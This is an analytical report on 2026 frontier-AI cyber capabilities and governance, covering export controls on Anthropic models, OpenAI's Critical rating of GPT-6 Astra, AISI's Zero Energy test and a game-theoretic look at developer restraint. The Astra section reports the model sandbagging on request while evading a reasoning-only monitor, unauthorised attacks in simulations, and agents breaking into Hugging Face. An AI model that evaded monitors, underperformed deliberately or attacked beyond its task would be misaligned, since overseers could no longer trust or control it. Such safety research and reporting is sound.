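In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, as Mayer Brown explains, but did not apply to Fable 5. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for releasing these models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

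Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without harming defenders. The fix did cause some of the harm she predicted, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming.

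The 99% figure applies to one technique and provides little information about the next one. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

The solution seems to have had nothing to do with nationality. The order had barred foreigners from using Fable 5, yet foreigners everywhere regained access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign access. The government most likely used export law because it was the quickest way it had to take a model offline.

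### Whether the rules changed

The dispute did not lead to a law requiring testing before release. The executive order that set up voluntary testing dates from 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, and the August framework that followed was also voluntary. But companies now had a stronger reason to volunteer. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process.

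Several people objected to the government imposing the controls by private letter. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress called the action a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent process set out in law.

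Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which would make the next dispute easier to settle. The rating depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools rates 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

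By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also rate 0, so Anthropic was proposing a standard that would have decided the dispute in its own favour. The principle is still sensible, provided the assessor tests the most a jailbreak can achieve, not just the examples in the first report.

CNAS has proposed a better process, in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and run them on several developers' models before the government chooses a response. This testing would have produced the missing comparison of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by someone other than Anthropic.

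Foreign access to Anthropic's strongest model remained limited after the controls ended. In September, only selected US organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic did not give it to AISI to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By December, AISI had access again and had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

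## How OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra was set and then checked

The US government acted against Fable 5 without publishing a standard for when a model is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI has a standard for its own models, called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model but does not forbid its release.

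### What "High" and "Critical" mean

In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It might do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the two conditions for Critical that OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.5, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that it can build "functional" zero-day exploits of every severity, "without human intervention", in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

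A model that can repeatedly break into ordinary companies with decent defences, using well-known methods, would probably be rated High because it saves attackers a great deal of skilled labour. To be rated Critical, it would have to defeat strong defences, either by finding new flaws in many important systems or by inventing a new way to break in.

Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and which defences make a target "hardened", so a benchmark score alone cannot determine the rating.

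After rating a model, OpenAI assesses whether its safeguards are good enough for that level. At Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. For Astra, OpenAI staff described the safeguards in an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because some details could help attackers.

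### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, before it had finished testing the model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection against theft of the model, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert staff to risky actions.

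Some of the other delays happened because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company then stopped some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says Astra played no part in the break-in. The two episodes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much delay the cyber rating alone caused.

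OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users and software developers access over the following days.

Anthropic had also announced a danger in April and held its model back, but it took nine weeks to put a model of the same class on general release. OpenAI began its release less than four weeks after its first warning. Anthropic said in April that its safeguards were not ready, while OpenAI said in September that its safeguards were. OpenAI also had a published threshold for its decision, so outsiders could at least compare Astra's results with it.

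The products were more alike than this suggests. At launch, the public version of Astra refused to write even a demonstration exploit, and OpenAI reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers. This arrangement was closer to Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than to OpenAI's April release of GPT-5.5.

### The safeguards added for Astra

OpenAI planned for two dangers: that criminals would misuse Astra, and that Astra would attack something on its own initiative.

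OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks more reliably. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because 8.5% still got through, OpenAI also uses other safeguards. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. Accounts that look risky get a more cautious version of the model.

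Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that vetted defenders can get past some of these restrictions through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two access tiers OpenAI introduced in August. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. It still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more advanced requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI rated only High, complied with 95% of what appears to be the same set.

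Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These searches had an advantage over real attackers because they had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

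To address the second danger, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. Astra has also become harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to deliberately do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that saw only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on a decoy target.

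AISI examined this problem before the release and found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI did not test whether Astra does evade monitoring, and it could not complete its tests on multi-step tasks.

OpenAI also argued that the monitor would have little to catch, because Astra never went after the decoy targets in tests where nobody told it to. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is a reason to doubt how far OpenAI's test result generalises.

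### OpenAI's evidence for the rating

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI ran its benchmarks without the safeguards it uses in its products.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 78.5% | 100% |
| Exploits for V8 flaws disclosed June–August 2026 | OpenAI | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | 30.3% | 42.4% |
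| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | OpenAI | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted software) | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | Irregular | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | Irregular | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | Irregular | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | Irregular | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | Irregular | 27% | 59% |

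OpenAI suspects that Astra learned about some of ExploitBench's 41 public flaws during training, which would make its perfect score less impressive. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended.

Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on the newer flaws, but memorisation may explain only part of that drop, because OpenAI seems to have scored the two tests differently. On ExploitBench, a model's score is based on its best result from five attempts at each flaw. The 39% can't be the share of the 20 newer flaws that Astra exploited, since that would be 7.8 flaws, so it is presumably an average over many attempts. A model that succeeds in 39% of independent, equally hard attempts would succeed at least once in five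 tries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). Real flaws vary in difficulty, so Astra's five-try success rate would probably be lower.

The newer test is still the better evidence. Astra succeeded about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that the models could not have learned about beforehand through the benchmark's age or publicity. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks.

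The improvement on ExploitGym is smaller. Astra scored three points higher than the 39.5% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. The two scores are probably not comparable, because OpenAI has since moved to a version of the benchmark that has fewer tasks and keeps the models offline.

The tests closest to the definition of Critical were two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra standard research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to break into both. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

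Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours. GPT-5.5 had searched for days in a similar test in April without producing a complete exploit.

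These results are strong evidence for "functional" and "without human intervention", but weaker evidence for "many", since one browser and one kernel are only two systems. The ten successes on Sandbox Bench add to the count, but they involve smaller components, such as programs that read particular file formats. OpenAI also withheld the names and settings of its targets to protect their users, so outsiders can't judge how well defended the targets were.

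### Irregular's tests

The system card's only outside measurement of Astra's hacking ability comes from Irregular, whose FrontierCyber suite uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the results don't follow that order closely. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was almost the same at all three lower levels. Astra's 39% on hard challenges is evidence of a large improvement over the older model, but those challenges may not be much harder than the medium ones. The elite level has only seven challenges, so a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

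Some of the successes involved serious new flaws. Astra found a memory error in a widely used database system that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it, and the attack worked on the latest version. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, though with the browser's sandbox switched off. It found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages when the app only had permission to read them.

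Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both findings can be right, since the two may have used different targets, and OpenAI allowed Astra many assistants and well over a day of work. They may also define "hardened" differently, and a rating that depends on this word needs a shared definition.

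Irregular writes that it "worked with OpenAI" on the evaluation and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. Neither its report nor the system card states who paid for the work or whether OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. OpenAI usually offers payment and checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, so it may well have done both here. Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's rating, which is some evidence that Irregular reached its own conclusions.

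### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports a government test of Astra's hacking ability, appeared on 1 December, 89 days after Astra's release. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about 1 October, which accounts for some of the delay.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems are in separate forests, which are self-contained installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An attacker who controls one forest doesn't automatically control another. Help Net Security lists further defences, including signed or encrypted internal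 traffic, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, and a separate workstation for administrators.

The models had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. Windows stores the hash instead of the password, and an attacker can often log in with it directly. Scoring is easy because the hash is either correct or wrong. AISI told the models what to find but gave no hints about how to find it.

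AISI had built a solution into The Last Ones, so it knew the task could be solved, but it had not done this for Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre's review of Zero Energy found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If every model had failed Zero Energy, AISI would not have known whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

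### What the models did

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release version) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

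AISI was surprised that Astra solved the range, because it had expected no model released in 2026 to do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

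GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate may be below 100%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is about 78%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6 Astra the bound is about 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure.

The difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer than the differences AISI found between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts, chance would produce a split of 12 out of 12 against 0 out of 3 just once in 455 times. But success rates can't separate the two Astra models, because neither failed a completed run. Only time and cost still distinguish them, so AISI's hardest range was already close to saturated when it published the first results.

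These calculations apply only to Zero Energy. Every run attacked the same network with the same weaknesses, so repeating the test provides little evidence of how often the models would succeed against other companies.

### How much the caveats matter

The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected internal machines from the start without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", and its own checks had not caught the error. The result is therefore not evidence that Astra could get through the outer defences.

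AISI's earlier ranges also started after the intruder had gained access, so the mistake doesn't explain why Zero Energy was so much harder for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real companies misconfigure routers too, but the mistake left the network weaker than its designers intended in a test meant mainly to measure performance against strong defences. AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

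The network also had no security team. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or locked the intruder out. This matters because Irregular had found that evasion was the one area where Astra (52%) barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol (51%). A median attack of 15 or 42 hours would also give an alert team plenty of time to respond.

Two missing defences made the target easier to attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects the password hashes of logged-in users, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards. A company with both defences in place might have blocked some of the models' attack routes.

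Other differences could make the simulated network either easier or harder to break into than a real company's. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also has no careless employees or forgotten old servers, which attackers often exploit. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

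AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, as it normally does when measuring ability. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cybersecurity functions requires separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The rating, however, is about what the model can do without those limits.

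### Whether the rating holds up

Zero Energy mostly concerns the second condition for Critical, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. It is good evidence that Astra can devise new methods and carry them out without help. The evidence that it can do so "end-to-end" is weaker, because the router error let the models skip the first stage. Whether the target was "hardened" is debatable, given the missing defenders and the disabled protection. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's findings support OpenAI's assessment, though AISI also asked readers to interpret them with nuance.

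The main evidence that Astra meets the first condition, on zero-days in many hardened systems, is still OpenAI's own. Irregular confirmed that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in important software, but not in fully hardened targets. The combined evidence makes the Critical rating reasonable but does not prove that Astra fully meets either condition. The distinction between High and Critical also looks meaningful, since the model rated High never solved Zero Energy and the models rated Critical always did.

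OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher rating in a doubtful case. If Astra was only High, the mistake led OpenAI to add some unnecessary safeguards and inconvenience some customers. If OpenAI had wrongly rated a Critical model High, it could have released the model with too little protection, and AISI's result would have come three months too late to prevent that.

AISI's test also doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release Astra, because that decision depended on the safeguards, which AISI had switched off. The public evidence that those safeguards are strong enough comes from OpenAI and from testers whose results OpenAI summarised.

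Those safeguards will also matter less as other developers catch up. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Counting from Astra's release, that lag would end between January and March.

How Astra compares with its closed rivals is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* took the results to mean that the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but by early December AISI had reported no Zero Energy results for Mythos Preview or any other company's model, though it expects to test other developers' models. The fairest comparison would be with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, with the router fixed and the same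 budget for both.

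## What restraint and disclosure are worth to competing developers

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August. Each gave up sales or research time while its main competitor could carry on. The competitor's actions largely determine whether such a sacrifice makes anyone safer and whether it benefits the company that makes it.

### A game between two developers

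A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two developers, A and B, each have a model that is dangerously good at hacking, and each must release or restrict it. Releasing earns a developer 2. If anyone releases, attackers cause harm of 10, and each developer bears 30% of it, or 3, through lawsuits, new regulation and attacks on its own systems. Everyone else bears the remaining 40%. A second release adds no harm, because attackers need only one model.

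| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −3, B gets −1 |
| **A releases** | A gets −1, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B restricts, A does better by restricting too (0 instead of −1). If B releases, the harm happens anyway, and A does better by releasing (−1 instead of −3). "Both restrict" and "both release" are therefore stable, since neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second if they don't trust each other.

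The payoffs also determine how much the developers must trust each other to restrict. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *p*, restricting gives A an average payoff of −3(1 − *p*), while releasing gives −1 whatever B does. Restricting is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of restricting should release, even though both would be better off if both restricted.

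The result changes if each developer bears only 15% of the harm. Its share is then 1.5, less than the 2 it earns, so it releases whatever its rival does. Both developers then get 0.5, more than they would get from mutual restraint, while outsiders bear harm of 7. The developers would have no reason to agree to hold back, so a government would have to change their incentives, for example by making them liable for more of the damage.

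Safeguards can make release worthwhile for everyone. If both developers' safeguards cut the harm from 10 to 3, each developer bears 0.9 of it, and their combined earnings of 4 exceed the total harm. But if the safeguards cut the harm only to 6, each developer bears 1.8 and still profits from releasing, although the total harm now exceeds their combined earnings. A developer may therefore settle for weaker safeguards than the public should accept. If only one developer has safeguards, attackers can use the other's model, so the safeguards prevent no harm.

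That last conclusion depends on the second release adding no harm. Suppose it adds 8, of which each developer bears 2.4. Releasing after a rival then gives −3.4, against −3 for restricting, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. It therefore matters whether two models are really equal. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 66 flaws that GPT-5.5 did not, so an attacker who already had an unfiltered GPT-5.5 would still have gained from Mythos Preview.

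### Races and cooperation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Precautions slow a team down. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution, from 0 to 1. If the teams know each other's skill, and each considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it took more, the second team could cut its own precautions just enough to win, and would prefer that gamble to losing. A lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance.

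In this model, danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so a report that two AI models are nearly equal could pressure the leader to hurry. But in the two-developer game, reliable information that a rival is restricting its model makes restraint safer. Outside testers may do more to encourage caution by reporting on developers' safeguards than by ranking their models. The race model fits hacking only loosely, however, because the developer that comes second can still sell its AI system, and that system can still cause harm.

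*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety, including trust and a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates while others do not. Selling a restricted model to vetted defenders reduces that loss. If a restricting developer in the game earns 1 from such sales, it gets 1 when its rival restricts and −2 when its rival releases. Restricting is then its better choice if it believes its rival is more than one-third likely to restrict, whereas without the sales the threshold is two-thirds. Paid programmes for defenders may therefore make restraint easier to sustain, whatever their effect on security.

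### How much time the restriction bought

The argument for Anthropic's restriction is that defenders needed time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Figures from IAPS support this. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026, so a defender who waits for a public warning may be too late. By early June, partners had used Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*.

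After a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. GPT-5.5 was released 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. An organisation that installs updates every 90 days had about an 18% chance of installing one in that time, and a 70% chance in the 63 days before Fable 5 came out. The delay therefore helped software makers such as Mozilla, which could fix their own code quickly, much more than it helped a water company that runs old software.

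OpenAI probably shortened Anthropic's head start when it released GPT-5.5, though the opposing argument is that the release ended it. The exploit benchmarks suggest that GPT-5.5 was not a full substitute, and OpenAI's filters limited it further. Anthropic evidently thought it still had a lead in June, when it warned that competitors might release similar models within six to 12 months. Anthropic then relaxed the restriction itself by releasing Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) points out.

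The value of the delay also depends on who the attackers are. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, believes that the leading intelligence services have probably had similar abilities for years, and that the best criminal groups can duplicate some of them. He offers no direct evidence about the intelligence services. If he is right, restricting Mythos Preview mainly kept it from less skilled criminals and from countries without comparable services. Lewis expects cybercrime to surge as these tools spread, which is a reason to value even a short delay.

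Restraint also disadvantaged some defenders. Fox noted in April, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, that no company or government in Europe was known to have access. Defenders without access benefited from the patches that Glasswing's members wrote for shared software, but could not use the model to check their own software.

### What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

The safety frameworks of the three leading American developers all take competitors' behaviour into account, but they differ in how much they allow.

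OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025), allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that validates this.

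If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a similar model with safeguards that scored 3, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above 3, provided it met the other conditions. Its promise to stay above the competitor prevents a downward spiral, because the competitor could not cite OpenAI as an excuse to go lower. But the least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards.

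Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other developers' safeguards, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This part of the framework does not include the requirement to announce an adjustment, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without any public statement.

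OpenAI wrote the framework for a time when it had no Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and would revise it. When it rated Astra Critical two weeks later, on 1 September, it still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

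Anthropic changed its position more fundamentally. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

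Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

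The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in two situations. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections. Neither commitment covers the most difficult situation, a close race with a careless competitor. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) had already clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

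Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can automate or greatly accelerate research. Neither would apply to a model that was excellent at hacking but not at research.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This passage does not require Google to announce that it has relied on a competitor's weak protections, or to keep its own stronger than the competitor's.

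| Developer and version | How competitors affect its decisions | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones | It must confirm the facts, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | It promises delays only if it clearly leads or if all relevant rivals have strong protections | It plans a set of protections regardless of rivals |
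| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | It counts similar public models when judging how much risk a release adds | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable |

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also consider risk relative to competitors. It warns that companies may lack the information to do this credibly, because they would need to assess a rival model's abilities and verify that its protections are weaker. Even AISI, which had special access, could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards in April, and Anthropic would have had much less information.

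Google's reasoning is sound if the second model adds nothing, but a developer has an interest in believing this about its own model. A developer that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards will conclude that its own release is harmless. If two developers make this mistake, each can justify its release by pointing to the other's.

### Restraint without an agreement

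OpenAI's experience suggests that restraint can use substantial computing power and delay releases. In the summer, the company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it disclosed that it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

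OpenAI has since asked for common standards, so that careful developers are not at a disadvantage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that pausing its most capable models hurt the company competitively. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the pause as an example of a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

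Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said that security incidents had nothing to do with the decision. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will not follow most of its own proposals for slowing down unless the rest of the industry does. Both companies showed some restraint without a binding agreement and asked for rules that would bind everyone. The game predicts this from developers that prefer mutual restraint but do not fully trust each other. The same behavior would also suit a company that wanted to slow its competitors, so the requests alone do not reveal either company's motives.

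### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A developer can gain from making its model sound more dangerous than it is, most obviously through publicity. Mythos Preview drew concern from people well outside the technology industry, including the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, quotes a security specialist who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Marcus praised Anthropic's restraint but agreed with a friend that outsiders can't separate real concern from marketing without government oversight. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, expressed the same suspicion when he complained about "fear-based marketing."

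Investors are another possible audience. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) asked what a model too dangerous to release meant for Anthropic's coming share sale. Anthropic confidentially filed for that sale on 1 June, the day before it expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A public belief that its next model was far ahead would therefore have been valuable, which is evidence of a motive to exaggerate but not evidence that Anthropic did so.

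Exaggeration could also influence regulation. Established companies may welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller competitors. Lewis alleges that part of the alarm about Mythos came from a publicity campaign meant to support such "regulatory capture", but his article gives no evidence of a plan. Anthropic does openly support giving the government power to block unsafe releases. Its warnings also worked against it in June, when David Sacks used them to defend the order that took Fable 5 offline.

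That episode gave Anthropic a reason to play down its model's abilities. In April it stood to gain from describing a large advance over other models, but by June it stood to gain from showing that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Both claims can be true because the June flaws were easy to find. But a developer will probably choose what to emphasize based on whether it is recruiting partners or resisting a ban.

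Capability thresholds give developers a more regular reason to understate what their models can do. OpenAI requires expensive safeguards during the development of models rated Critical that it does not require for those rated High. Developers have some room to avoid such a rating, because many thresholds depend on judgement. In February, for instance, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

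There is little direct evidence that either company has hidden a dangerous ability, and OpenAI gave early warning that Astra might be Critical. However, a Critical rating also advertises the model's strength, so even this admission had some commercial value, despite its drawbacks for the company.

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about how seriously it treats AI's dangers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasises how much of the filing concerns danger, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zvi thinks the filing plays the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary one. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the 93 pages are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

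### Whether Anthropic could have served everyone

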